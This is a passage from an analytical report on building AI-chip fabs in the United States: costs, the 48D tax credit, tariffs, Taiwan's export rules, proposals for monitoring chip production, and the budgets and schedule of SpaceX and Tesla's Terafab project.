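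Europe is home to ASML and Zeiss but has little leading-edge production. TSMC's joint venture in Dresden will make 28 and 16 nanometre chips, with €5 billion of German aid. Intel abandoned plans for a more advanced plant in Magdeburg in 2025, although Germany had offered the company about €10 billion.

The United States is far from the most likely war zones and close to the largest AI developers, but it builds fabs slowly. In *No Permits, No Fabs* (2021), John VerWey of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology measured how long fabs built between 1990 and 2020 took to go from the start of construction to production.

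| Site | Average construction time | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 days | Materials and machine makers | Earthquakes |
| South Korea | 620 days | HBM and experienced staff | Closeness to North Korea |
| Taiwan | 654 days | TSMC and its suppliers | Risk of blockade, imported fuel |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 days | ASML and research centres | Expensive power, few advanced fabs |
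| United States | 736 days | Safety from attack, tax credit | Permits, labour and distant suppliers |

The average time to build a chip plant in the United States rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s. These times exclude permitting before construction, which also takes longer in the United States than in Taiwan. Construction workers are scarce too. TSMC's Phoenix expansion employs 12,000 to 15,000 of them (Cirrone, 2026, *Trump to break ground on massive Arizona chip plant expansion*), and a developer building nearby would have to compete for them.

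Reliable power matters more than cheap power. If a module draws 150 megawatts all year, its electricity costs about $440 per wafer at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly the American industrial price. Doubling that price would add another $440, or 1.4 per cent of the $31,000 wafer cost estimated earlier. A power cut is far more expensive. When a winter storm hit the Texas grid in February 2021, Samsung's Austin fab lost power and needed more than a month to return to normal.

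Water is a similar problem. TSMC's first Arizona fab needs about 18 million litres a day, though recycling can reduce what it takes from the city to less than a quarter of that. Taiwan is wetter, but during the 2021 drought its government stopped irrigating farmland to save water for other users, and TSMC trucked in water.

Some AI developers have rich investors in the Persian Gulf, but building there is politically difficult. TSMC reportedly discussed an advanced fab in the United Arab Emirates in 2025. Patel and colleagues report that the talks collapsed because the US government wanted sovereign control over the site. C.C. Wei later said that TSMC had no plans for a fab in the Middle East.

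### What American production costs

Published estimates of how much more it costs to make chips in the United States range from under 10 per cent to 50 per cent, partly because they measure different things. The best-known comparison is a 2020 study by Boston Consulting Group, *Government Incentives and US Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing*. The Semiconductor Industry Association commissioned it, and its members stood to receive the subsidies the study recommended. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, gave the highest figure in 2022. In 2025, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, and the research firm TechInsights, which sells its analysis to the chip industry, gave much lower figures.

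| Source | Extra cost compared with Taiwan | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Boston Consulting Group | About 30% | Building and running a fab for ten years, after government support |
| Chang | 50% | Making a chip |
| TechInsights | Under 10% | Processing a wafer in Arizona |
| Su | 5–20% | What AMD pays for chips from Arizona |

Boston Consulting Group attributed 40 to 70 per cent of the gap to more generous government support abroad. Without that support, its 30 per cent estimate would fall to between 9 and 18 per cent, which is close to Su's range. The lower figures are plausible because machines account for most of a wafer's cost, and ASML charges about the same everywhere. Chang spoke before the Arizona fab had made any chips. All four figures are for an experienced manufacturer, so an AI developer's costs would probably be higher.

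### The investment tax credit

The American tax credit for chip plants, Section 48D of the tax code, is large enough to close most or all of this gap. Congress created it in the CHIPS Act of 2022 at 25 per cent of eligible investment and raised it to 35 per cent in 2025. A developer can claim it for a fab that makes chips only for its own use. A developer that owes too little tax to use the credit can choose to receive it as a payment, which matters to AI labs that make losses.

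Suppose a fab costs $30 billion, including $3 billion for land, offices and other items that do not qualify for the credit. The credit is 35 per cent of the remaining $27 billion, or $9.45 billion, which cuts the owner's net cost to $20.55 billion. The owner must also subtract the credit from the cost it writes off for tax, so the credit works like a discount on the plant. If the plant is depreciated over five years and makes 240,000 wafers a year, the credit cuts depreciation from $25,000 to about $17,100 per wafer, and the total cost per wafer at full output from $31,000 to $23,100.

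The credit also makes it cheaper to own a fab as insurance against a supply failure. A module running at half capacity with TSMC's yield would cost its owner about $1.6 billion a year more than buying the same wafers from TSMC at $30,000 each, compared with $3.5 billion more without the credit. If the fab has a 50 per cent chance of preventing a $50 billion loss when supply fails, it breaks even at a 6 per cent annual probability of failure with the credit, compared with 14 per cent without it.

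To qualify, the owner must begin construction by 31 December 2026, either by starting significant physical work, such as digging foundations, or by incurring 5 per cent of the project's cost. It must then keep making progress on the project. Clearing the site does not count as significant physical work, and a deposit on a scanner that arrives a year later generally does not count towards the 5 per cent.

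Congress may extend the deadline. On 19 November, Senators John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced S.5809, a bill to extend it by five years (박, 2026, *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력*). The bill went to the Senate Finance Committee, whose leaders from both parties had said in August that they would pursue an extension. Under the law as of early December, a fab begun in January 2027 would not qualify for the tax credit.

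The deadline gives even an undecided company a reason to start construction. Suppose early foundations cost $500 million, which the company would lose if it abandoned the project, and there is an even chance that Congress will extend the credit. Starting now is then worthwhile if the chance of finishing the fab is more than about 10 per cent. Groundbreakings in late 2026 are therefore especially weak evidence that a plant will open.

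### Grants and the government's stake in Intel

The CHIPS Act also provided $39 billion in manufacturing grants. By the end of 2024, the Commerce Department had finalised awards of up to $7.9 billion for Intel, $6.6 billion for TSMC, $6.2 billion for Micron and $4.7 billion for Samsung. TSMC's award was about a tenth of the $65 billion it then planned to invest in Arizona, so the tax credit is worth much more to a large fab. The department has committed most of the grant money, so a new entrant cannot count on any. States add their own support, as Texas has for Terafab.

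Companies that take a federal grant or the tax credit generally may not expand advanced production in China for ten years, and the government can reclaim the money if they do. In August 2025, the government also agreed to buy 433.3 million Intel shares at $20.47 each, a stake of just under 10 per cent. It paid the $8.9 billion from grants that Intel had been awarded but not yet received and from a programme to make secure chips for the military.

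The government took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. But it received the right to buy another 5 per cent of the company at $20 a share if Intel's ownership of its foundry business falls below 51 per cent. An AI developer that wanted to buy control of Intel's fabs would have to deal with the US government as a large shareholder, and the purchase could increase the government's stake.

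### Tariffs

American tariffs on chips currently give an AI developer little reason to own a fab. In January 2026, President Trump imposed a 25 per cent duty on a narrow group of advanced AI chips and products containing them under Section 232, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), exempts chips for American data centres, as well as those for research, start-ups, repairs, the public sector, and consumer and industrial uses.

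The data-centre exemption let the United States import $143.2 billion of computer processing units with hardly any duty in the first half of 2026, according to Hsiao (2026) in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*. A 25 per cent duty on all of them would have cost $36 billion.

The exemption could end. The commerce secretary had to report on the data-centre market by 1 July, but the department had not published the report by late August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026). Stan cites an estimate by the Computer and Communications Industry Association that ending the exemption would cost the American economy $90 billion a year, eliminate 243,000 jobs, and cause about $450 billion of planned data-centre capacity to be cancelled, delayed or built abroad. The association represents companies such as Amazon and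 Google that would pay the duty, so its estimate may be high.

Trump's proclamation also set out a possible second phase, with broader tariffs and relief for companies that invest in American chip production. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in September that companies producing in the United States would not pay and that others should expect to, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). An arrangement with Taiwan, announced in January, shows how the relief might work. A Taiwanese company building an American fab can import 2.5 times its planned capacity free of Section 232 duties during construction, and 1.5 times its new capacity afterwards. A company building a module with 20,000 wafer starts per month could import chips from 50,000 wafers a month duty-free.

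The government has not said whether an AI developer with its own fab would receive similar terms. If a developer did, the tariff relief on its imported chips could be worth more than the fab's own output. Without that relief, a developer with an American logic fab would pay most of a broad tariff, because it would still import HBM and perhaps send its dies to Taiwan for packaging.

A second phase could make an American fab more expensive, because the proclamation allows tariffs on chipmaking machines. If a $30 billion fab included $10 billion of imported machines, a 25 per cent duty would add $2.5 billion, more than a quarter of what the tax credit saves.

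After the groundbreaking for TSMC's fifth Arizona fab on 4 December, Trump threatened tariffs of up to 300 per cent on companies that do not produce in the United States, according to Lee (2026) in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*. No such rate has been published. The US Trade Representative has separately proposed duties of up to 25 per cent on Korean products over excess manufacturing capacity. Chips are exempt from those duties because Section 232 already covers them, according to 안 (2026) in the Korean newspaper Electronic Times.

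Tariff threats also encourage companies to announce large investments. Stimson reported in *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (2026) that Wei himself had announced another $100 billion for Arizona, for a potential total of $365 billion. This conflicts with the report that TSMC had corrected Trump's figure. A day later, Focal News' *TSMC Breaks Ground on $265B Arizona Expansion* (2026) still gave the total as $265 billion.

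### Taiwan's limits on moving new processes

Taiwan restricts which processes TSMC can use abroad. In April 2025, its parliament amended the Statute for Industrial Innovation so that the government can refuse large or sensitive investments abroad, or attach conditions to them, on national-security grounds. In late 2025, officials described the policy as "N-2", meaning a process used abroad must be at least two generations behind the newest one in Taiwan. They had earlier described a gap of one generation.

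If a new generation arrives every two to three years, the N-2 rule keeps foreign fabs four to six years behind. TSMC's current plans would lead to a similar delay even without the rule. It began volume production at 3 nanometres in Taiwan at the end of 2022 and plans to do so in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027.

Trump said on 4 December that the fifth Arizona fab would be the first to make 1.4-nanometre chips, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Says TSMC’s Planned Arizona Investment Will Reach $365 Billion* (2026). TSMC plans to make them in Taichung in 2028, so Trump may have meant the first fab in the United States. If Taiwan applies its N-2 rule strictly, Arizona could not make these chips until about 2032 to 2034.

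A developer that invites TSMC to run a plant on its site would therefore probably get an older process. Hiring TSMC's engineers would not get around the rule, because Taiwan lists manufacturing technology at 14 nanometres and below as a national core technology, and anyone who passes its secrets abroad can go to prison. Intel and Samsung are easier partners in this respect, because Intel's process is already American and Samsung is installing its 2-nanometre process in Texas, although South Korea also controls exports of important chip technology.

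Taiwan is also tightening its controls on finished products. *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) describes a plan to match the American foreign direct product rule, which covers some foreign goods made with American technology. The plan is meant to stop companies from sending restricted chips and AI servers through Taiwan to China.

### The national-security argument

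The US government justifies its support for domestic fabs mainly by the country's dependence on imports. According to the Federal Register text, the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but fully manufactures only about 10 per cent of those it needs. The military needs chips for radar, communications, electronic warfare and missile guidance, and some must survive extreme conditions. Power grids, nuclear reactors and hospitals also depend on chips. Patel and colleagues cite an estimate that the 2021 shortage, which mostly affected older types, cost about $240 billion, or 1 per cent of US GDP.

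An AI developer's fab would help the military only a little. The armed forces buy perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of the chips sold in the United States, often older or radiation-resistant types that a fab built for accelerators could not make. The military needs more accelerators as it uses more AI, but the fab would help meet that need only if the developer sold it some. The government could require such sales in return for its support.

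Morris Chang called the American effort "a very expensive exercise in futility". Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Michel (2026) argues in *CHIPS Act Tax Credit* that Congress should let the credit expire and so stop subsidising data centres and AI. Pat Gelsinger, who now invests in chip start-ups, replies that tariffs give companies a reason to build in the United States and the credit makes it affordable. He points out that the third phase of China's national chip fund has about $47.5 billion, more than all the CHIPS Act's manufacturing grants combined.

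Spread over ten years, a $9.45 billion credit costs taxpayers about $950 million a year. If a blockade of Taiwan had a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, the fab would have to prevent roughly $47 billion of damage to the American economy in a blockade to justify the credit. That is about 5 per cent of the roughly $1 trillion that Bloomberg Economics expects a year-long blockade to cost the country. One module would supply wafers equal to about 7 per cent of the world's 2025 output of advanced logic. The subsidy could therefore pay for itself, but only if the fab's chips reached the industries that needed them, and an AI developer might keep them all.

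If several governments subsidise fabs at once, they may duplicate capacity and leave some plants half empty when demand falls. Today's shortage reduces this concern, but it may end before fabs begun now reach full production, around 2030 or later. A country also needs spare capacity in an emergency, though somebody has to pay for it in ordinary years.

**Retaliation and conflicting policies.** *US plan for broader chip tariffs would deepen protectionism* (Ma, 2026), published by a Chinese state outlet, quotes analysts who expect American tariffs to raise costs and distort investment without bringing much production back. China has an interest in discouraging the tariffs and has already shown it can retaliate by restricting metal exports.

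American policy can hurt even friendly companies. SK Hynix's subsidiary Solidigm dropped plans for two plants in New York State, worth about $45 billion, to make flash memory for data storage. According to Lee, it had hoped to finance them partly with profits from an expanded plant in China, but the US government did not approve the machines for that expansion. SK Hynix is still building a $4 billion HBM packaging plant in Indiana, which should begin mass production in the second half of 2029.

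Taiwan's main objection is that moving production abroad weakens its "silicon shield", the hope that other countries will protect the island because they need its chips. In 2025, Lutnick proposed that the United States and Taiwan each make half of the chips that America needs, and Taiwan's government rejected the idea. The usual reply to the objection is that Taiwan will remain indispensable for many years. TSMC still has more than 90 per cent of its capacity there, and expects about 30 per cent of its 2-nanometre and more advanced capacity to be in Arizona when its planned fabs are complete. A single developer's fab would hardly change that. The shield may not deter China anyway, for the reasons given earlier, and American forces would find it easier to help Taiwan in a long war if American industry still had chips.

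Akimitsu gives a more general reason to think subsidies can work. Supply is concentrated because of where people built factories and refineries, not where minerals lie in the ground, so industrial policy can change that. But a policy that reduces concentration can still cost more than it is worth.

### Monitoring chip production

Some researchers want governments to be able to limit AI development by controlling the supply of chips, which is easier when few companies make them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations and require approval for those above 10^22. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be kept in a monitored facility. To enforce these rules, the coalition would find existing AI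 chips and track every new one from the fab. The paper warns that supply-chain bottlenecks are likely to loosen the longer governments wait.

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) also describe a simpler plan, a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips. Governments would need to know only that the few dozen most advanced fabs had stopped making AI chips, not what anyone was computing. They could use satellite images and electricity use to confirm that a fab had shut down. Barnett and colleagues argue that such a moratorium could delay dangerous AI by decades, depending on how early it began.

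They also rated how ready each monitoring measure is. The last column of the table considers what would change if AI developers owned fabs.

| Measure | Readiness | Likely effect of developer-owned fabs |
|---|---|---|
| Detect new fabs | High | Little, since fabs are large and take years to build |
| Confirm that a fab has shut down | High | More sites to watch, by the same methods |
| Track chips shipped by manufacturers | High | Harder, because the maker and user are the same company |
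| Restrict machines and materials | Medium | Little while ASML is the only source of EUV scanners |
| Inspect working fabs | Medium | More sites to inspect |
| Check monitoring features built into chips | Low | Harder, because the developer controls both design and production |

When TSMC makes chips for Nvidia, an inspector can compare TSMC's shipments with Nvidia's receipts and then with the purchases of Nvidia's customers. A developer that makes chips for its own data centres does not sell them, so the inspector loses those independent records.

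Small errors in the developer's records could hide many chips. A module that processes 240,000 wafers a year, with 62 candidate dies on each, makes 14.9 million dies. If the developer reported a yield one percentage point below the true one, it could hide 149,000 working dies, enough for 74,000 accelerators. Inspectors would therefore have to count dies as well as wafers. They could also check purchases of HBM, because those accelerators would need about 600,000 stacks and only three companies make HBM.

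The opposing view is that domestic fabs would be easier to inspect. The US government cannot send inspectors into a Taiwanese plant without Taiwan's consent, but it can regulate a fab in Texas or Arizona directly. It could require inspections as a condition of the tax credit, and American law could protect employees who report hidden production. A fab is also much harder to hide or move than the chips it makes. The high readiness ratings for detecting fabs and confirming shutdowns support this view.

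Easier access for American inspectors is a stronger argument for national regulation than for an agreement with China. It does not reassure China, which would want to check American fabs itself, just as the United States would want to check Chinese ones. A few more fabs would make a complete moratorium only slightly harder to verify, because each side could see from outside whether they were running. Limits on the number or use of chips would be harder to verify, because inspectors would have to enter the fabs, and each developer would have trade secrets to protect. Developers that owned fabs would also have more to lose from a moratorium, since a $30 billion fab keeps costing money after it stops running, and they would probably lobby against one.

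## The Terafab project of SpaceX and Tesla

Terafab is Elon Musk's plan to make AI chips in Texas for Tesla, SpaceX and xAI, which SpaceX bought in February 2026. It involves two plants. Tesla is building a small test line at its car factory near Austin to try out the manufacturing process. SpaceX plans a far larger plant at Gibbons Creek in Grimes County, between Houston and College Station, to make chips in volume. News reports often call both plants Terafab, which is one reason the published budgets and dates seem to conflict.

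### From the announcement to the first delay

Musk announced the project in Austin in March 2026. He said that Tesla and SpaceX would run it together and make one type of chip for cars and robots and another for data centres in orbit (Carlson and Grush, 2026, *Musk says Tesla, SpaceX, xAI chip project to kick off in Texas*). He expected xAI to use most of the chips and gave no dates.

Intel joined in April, the same month Tesla broke ground on the test line. According to SemiWiki, Musk told Tesla's investors that the line would cost about $3 billion, could make perhaps a few thousand wafers a month, and was "really intended to try out ideas". SpaceX would take charge of the first phase of the large plant.

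In May, SpaceX published the prospectus for its share offering and applied to Grimes County for tax relief on a plant that could cost $119 billion. The county's agreement took effect in June. On 6 August, the governor announced a first phase of more than $16.8 billion, with 3,000 jobs and a $30 million state grant, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* (2026).

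The talks with TSMC took place in October, and each side wanted to operate the plant. On SpaceX's earnings call on 20 October, Musk said the large plant should reach volume production in the third or fourth quarter of 2028. He called this timetable "highly aspirational", with "big error bars", according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite*.

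On 2 December, the American technology publication The Information reported that the project was running late. ASML had planned to deliver the first EUV scanner in December but postponed it to early 2027 because the building for it was not ready. Tesla had also discussed having Intel's own fabs make its AI chips if Terafab missed its deadlines. These details come from two summaries of the report, CFi.CN's *马斯克的Terafab被传“进度赶不上雄心”* (2026) and Yam News's *馬斯克造晶片卡關 關鍵設備傳延到明年* (2026).

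At Tesla's shareholder meeting a day later, Musk said that work on the test line was under way and that early construction had begun at Gibbons Creek, according to 东方财富网's *FSD入华、与SpaceX合并进展、机器人量产，马斯克在股东大会回应一切* (2026). Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) reported that Tesla still aims for volume production in late 2028 and expects to start commissioning machines in Austin in the first half of 2027, which is compatible with a scanner arriving early that year. Tesla gave no full construction schedule or cost.

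### Why Musk wants a plant

Musk wants to build the Terafab mainly because he thinks suppliers will not expand fast enough. Tesla already buys from Samsung, TSMC and Micron, but he says they cannot meet its future needs. "We either build the Terafab or we don't have the chips," he said in March. In January he also told investors that a plant would protect Tesla against geopolitical risks, according to SemiWiki.

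Musk expects his companies eventually to need chips for 100 to 200 gigawatts of new computing a year on Earth and for a terawatt a year in space. The terawatt alone is about 50 times Bernstein's estimate of the world's current supply. It is also hard to reconcile with SpaceX's own plans. The company has asked the US communications regulator for permission to launch one million data-centre satellites, and the small version that Musk showed in March would draw 100 kilowatts. A million of these would draw 100 gigawatts, so using a terawatt of chips a year would mean launching ten million satellites every year. If later satellites draw a megawatt each, as Musk expects, one year's chips would still be enough for all one million satellites.

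The evidence is much stronger for the more modest claim that chipmakers are expanding too slowly for a fast-growing buyer. TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, and memory makers expect shortages through 2028.

SpaceX described its position more cautiously to investors than Musk did on stage. In an April draft of the prospectus, it said it had no long-term contracts with "many" of its direct chip suppliers, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX targets in-house GPUs as it warns investors of chip supply, costs* (2026). In the May version, it said it had no such contracts and bought every GPU by individual purchase order, Tom's Hardware reported. SpaceX expects to keep buying a significant portion of its computing hardware from other companies. It also warned that Terafab may not succeed, and that SpaceX may then be unable to get enough chips elsewhere for its orbital plans.

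The lack of contracts matters more than the warning of failure, because companies list even remote risks in a prospectus. SpaceX apparently committed publicly to a fab before securing a long-term supply agreement, which is cheaper protection. Tesla, by contrast, has a $16.5 billion contract for chips from Samsung's fab in Taylor.

### Reconciling the budgets

The published figures differ mainly because they cover different parts of the project.

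| Figure | Where it appeared | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | Tesla's earnings call, April | The test line in Austin |
| $20–25 billion | Announcement and press coverage, March and April | An early estimate for Terafab, with no published breakdown |
| $55 billion | Grimes County notice, May | The "initial phases" of the large plant |
| $119 billion | The same notice | All phases of the large plant |
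| $16.8 billion | Governor's announcement, August | The first phase of the large plant |

The $16.8 billion figure probably covers one phase and the $55 billion figure two, so the smaller figure need not mean a cut. SpaceX's subsidiary TeraFab AI applied for state tax relief on four phases. If the first costs $16.8 billion and the other three split the rest of the $119 billion equally, each would cost about $34 billion. The first two phases would then cost about $51 billion together, close to the county's figure of $55 billion. Land or power plants might account for the remaining $4 billion.

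The tax filings fit this pattern. The site lies in two school districts, and TeraFab AI filed separately for each. The filings for one district list $10.37 billion for the first phase and $23.84 billion for each later phase, according to the local television station KBTX, as quoted on the TexAgs forum. The first phase would need another $6.4 billion in the second district to reach the governor's total.

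The Texas Comptroller, who reviews the applications, lists construction of the first phase as starting in 2026, the second in 2029 and the fourth in 2035. TeraFab AI says in its application that each phase would expand the plant "if constructed". The $119 billion is therefore the cost of a site that SpaceX might complete in the late 2030s.

### What SpaceX has actually promised

SpaceX's binding commitment is far smaller than $119 billion. *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) traces the project's finances through county, state and federal filings. Under the county agreement, SpaceX must invest $5 billion by the end of 2030, but it complies if it reaches 90 per cent of that. This minimum of $4.5 billion is less than 4 per cent of the $119 billion. SpaceX must also create 1,800 jobs by the end of 2035, though workers who transfer from Musk's other companies count towards that total.

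SpaceX can leave on 30 days' notice. It would then repay up to three years of the property tax it had avoided, minus what it had already paid the county in place of that tax. Because the site has little taxable property yet, leaving now would cost little more than the $10 million that fell due in August. If SpaceX leaves before 1 June 2027, it also avoids that year's $20 million payment. Leaving would become expensive only after SpaceX had installed a lot of equipment.

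In its prospectus, SpaceX described a "general framework" with Tesla for Terafab and said that neither Tesla nor Intel had to remain in the project. SpaceX and Tesla had not agreed on financial terms, ownership of intellectual property or how long they would work together, according to Electrek's *SpaceX S-1 reveals Tesla’s Terafab deal is far from done*.

A merger could settle these questions, because one company would pay for the plant and decide who gets the chips. Special committees at Tesla and SpaceX are negotiating an all-stock deal that would create a company worth about $3.5 trillion, according to *Tesla shareholders set to meet as SpaceX merger talks loom* (Sriram and Roy, 2026). At the December meeting, Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, said the committees had not reached an agreement and could not guarantee one.

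SpaceX can afford the first phase. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that SpaceX had about $105 billion in cash in late June, after its share and bond sales, and had promised rating agencies that it would keep at least $25 billion. But SpaceX also has to pay for data centres from the remaining $80 billion, and it was spending about $36 billion a year more than it took in. To fund the full $119 billion, it would have to issue new shares, take on new debt or earn much more.

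Federal support would help the first phase most. If all $16.8 billion qualified for the 35 per cent tax credit, the credit would be worth $5.9 billion. The year-end deadline for starting construction gives SpaceX a strong reason to begin early work at Gibbons Creek now, even if much of the plan is unsettled. The second phase would miss that deadline unless Congress extended it, and the fourth would miss even the five-year extension now before the Senate.

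### The process

Terafab is paying Intel to license 14A, the process that will follow Intel's 18A, according to The Information. Intel's staff are helping to choose machines, and Terafab's engineers are working out how to use parts of the process in their own production. Intel will not run the plant, as Peddie points out in *Tesla, SpaceX bet big on Terafab*. The licence is progress since the summer, when Cape Fear Advisors found no binding document that tied Intel to the project.

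Intel's 14A process is unfinished. Intel expects trial production in the second half of 2027 and volume production in 2028, according to CFi.CN. Borecraft's *Intel’s post-18A roadmap hangs on landing 14A foundry customers*, published in June, interpreted comments by Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, as pointing to dates a year later, but Intel has since said that 2028 is still on track. Even if Intel meets the earlier dates, Terafab would begin trial output before it, in mid-2027. Terafab would have to debug 14A at the same time as Intel, whereas GlobalFoundries licensed a process that Samsung was already bringing into production.

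TSMC discussed a licence too, but people involved in the talks doubt that the two sides can agree on who would be in control.

Under the reported backup plan, Intel would make Tesla's chips in its own fabs. Tesla would get chips without waiting for a new plant, and Intel would get the large outside customer it needs for 14A. But Tesla would be an ordinary foundry customer, relying on a supplier that could not make enough of its own processors in the third quarter of 2026.

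### The machines

In the summer, Terafab's team told ASML that it might need up to 100 machines between 2027 and 2030, at prices of up to $400 million each. This was an estimate, not an order. ASML has left most of that demand out of its production forecasts because people inside the company consider the plan too ambitious.

The size of the request depends on which machines it covers, which is unclear from the summaries. Yam News compares it with the 48 EUV scanners that ASML sold in 2025. If all 100 machines were EUV scanners, Terafab would take 25 a year, about half of that number, and might pay $40 billion, more than twice the budget for the first phase. At seven scanners per module, they would equip about 14 modules. If the 100 included the simpler scanners that every fab also needs, they would equip only about one module. The high price suggests that at least some are High-NA EUV scanners,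 which Intel plans to use for 14A.

Suppliers may still have sped up shipments of the first few machines, as Musk said, because ASML can find one scanner for a new customer far more easily than 25 a year. Adrien Sánchez of the research firm Yole Group told EE Times in the spring that ASML had allocated all its EUV output through 2027 to TSMC, Samsung and Intel, according to *Intel enters pact with Tesla and SpaceX for Terafab*. Sánchez expected the project to become an extension of Intel's fabs, with Musk's companies as the main customers. The project has remained separate so far, but the talks about using Intel's fabs are a step toward such an arrangement.

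### The staff

The Terafab team has grown from a few dozen people to nearly 300 within months, partly by hiring from TSMC and Intel in the United States. John Federspiel, a senior SpaceX engineer, coordinates the project. Gary Jiang, who spent 17 years at Intel and worked on the start of 18A production, leads Tesla's side. Tesla does most of the outside hiring, because SpaceX is a defence contractor and can sometimes employ only US citizens and permanent residents. Tesla's website listed 112 vacancies for Terafab, compared with five at SpaceX.

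Three hundred people are enough to plan a fab and run early experiments, but TSMC employs about 3,000 at its first Arizona fab. Total headcount matters less than how many of the staff have brought a recent process to high yield, a number nobody has published. Jiang's experience is unusually relevant because 14A builds on 18A. But Terafab is recruiting in the same small labor market as TSMC in Phoenix, Samsung in Taylor and Intel itself.

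### Memory and packaging

Musk wants the large plant to make logic chips, memory and finished packages under one roof. Memory is the least developed part of the plan. Terafab has not announced a licence for a DRAM process, though it is discussing partnerships with memory makers. *Terafab's Memory Wall* (TechInsights, 2026) considers Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron as possible partners and in-house development as the alternative.

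None of the three memory makers has an obvious need for the partnership, because they can already sell everything they make. Terafab could offer them money, land or logic dies for the base of HBM stacks. But the first phase's budget could not cover much memory production, because a typical DRAM fab alone costs at least $20 billion, which is more than the entire budget.

Terafab's engineers are also exploring chips that combine processor and memory, and new floor layouts that might make the fab faster to build. DRAM and logic need different manufacturing processes, so putting both on one chip would be a separate research project. Such chips might eventually reduce the need for HBM but are unlikely to help by 2028.

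Packaging is more manageable, since Intel has a working technology and is helping with the design, according to Peddie. A first packaging plant would also fit the budget. But the packages for orbital data centres would still need a source of memory.

### Whether the schedule is credible

The current targets are trial output in mid-2027 and volume production in the third quarter of 2028. The trial date presumably refers to Austin, and it already looks too early. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Terafab will reportedly receive its first EUV tool from ASML* cites SemiAnalysis, which expects the test building to take 15 months and its machines another six. Since groundbreaking was in April, the line would process its first wafers around January 2028. The same article relayed a report that the EUV scanner would arrive only in mid-2027. The Information later reported early 2027, which fits better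 with what Tesla told shareholders, but a scanner that arrives early may sit idle until the rest of the line is ready.

Wafers started in January 2028 would take 14 to 20 weeks to finish. The engineers could examine one complete batch, correct the faults and perhaps see a second batch before the end of the third quarter. They would then have to begin volume production at Gibbons Creek on a line that had barely begun running.

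The schedule for the large building is just as tight. The chip-industry writer damnang2 says in *Terafab is bullshit* that building a large advanced fab takes 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States. Construction starting in December 2026 would end in July 2028 at the Taiwanese pace and in early 2030 at the American pace. Exyte, which builds fabs, estimates that one takes 30 million to 40 million hours of labour. To do that work in 21 months, SpaceX would need about 9,000 to 11,000 workers on average, more than the 4,000 to 7,000 usually on a site at its peak. A smaller first phase would need fewer.

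SpaceX's tax filings suggest a slower start. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the company forecasts that taxable property at the site will be worth only $40 million in 2026 and $176 million a year later. The forecast then jumps to $4.2 billion for 2028 and reaches $10.7 billion the year after. Taxable value is lower than the amount spent because it allows for depreciation. But $4.2 billion is about a seventh of the price of one leading-edge module, so "volume production" in 2028 could mean little more than a small first line.

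The schedule has also begun to slip. In August, Peddie expected small batches of Tesla's AI5 chip from Austin by early 2027 and the first chips from Grimes County by the end of that year. Gibbons Creek would not reach full production before late 2029, even at the pace C.C. Wei gives for TSMC's own fabs. Musk said in October that he was not sure the companies could meet their schedule.

### The case for the project and the case against

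Supporters of Terafab can point to a chip shortage that most of the industry expects to last. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, called Musk "very serious" about the project and warned that chip capacity would remain short, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO confirms direct talks with Elon Musk about Terafab*. Fouquet would profit from a new customer, but ASML has taken little risk on the project, leaving most of the requested machines out of its forecasts.

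SpaceX also has advantages that most AI developers lack. It has a lot of cash, and Musk's companies could use the plant's output in cars, robots and satellites as well as data centres. The site should have its own gas-fired power plants, which would protect it from Texas grid failures like the one that stopped Samsung's Austin fab in 2021. It would take water from the Gibbons Creek Reservoir, which once cooled a coal plant.

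Peddie thinks the economics look sound in theory, and argues that saving even a few hundred dollars per chip would add up to billions a year. That saving seems too large for car and robot chips. For example, the earlier formulas give 143 candidate dies of 400 mm² per wafer, of which 96 work. At TSMC's reported price of $30,000 per wafer, each working die costs about $310. An owner that matched TSMC's costs might save $200 of this. A new owner would probably save nothing for several years, so a secure supply of chips is a better argument for Terafab than lower costs.

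Critics question Musk's timeline and motive. Electrek argues that he rushed out the announcement before SpaceX's share offering with nothing concrete behind it. Peddie cites a New York Times analysis of more than 600 of Musk's predictions and commitments since about 2000, which found that he had delivered fewer than one in five as promised. That record is a good reason to discount his dates, but a weaker guide to whether he will ever build a fab, because promises he fulfilled late count as broken.

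Local objections could delay the project. Nearly 900 of Grimes County's about 30,000 residents signed a petition for strict pollution controls and independent environmental oversight. They also worry that thousands of construction workers would strain roads and emergency services. Environmental groups object to the gas plants, particularly since Tesla sells solar panels and batteries.

### What a smaller plant would achieve

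The plant would still be useful if it fell short of a terawatt. UBS estimates that one logic module supplies 5.7 gigawatts of Blackwell Ultra hardware a year. The module costs about $30 billion and would need roughly $12 billion of memory capacity and $3 billion of packaging, so a complete plant would cost about $8 billion for each gigawatt of yearly output.

| Budget | Output a year at an experienced maker's yield | Output with twice the defects |
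|---|---|---|
| $16.8 billion | 2 GW | 1.2 GW |
| $55 billion | 7 GW | 4 GW |
| $119 billion | 15 GW | 9 GW |

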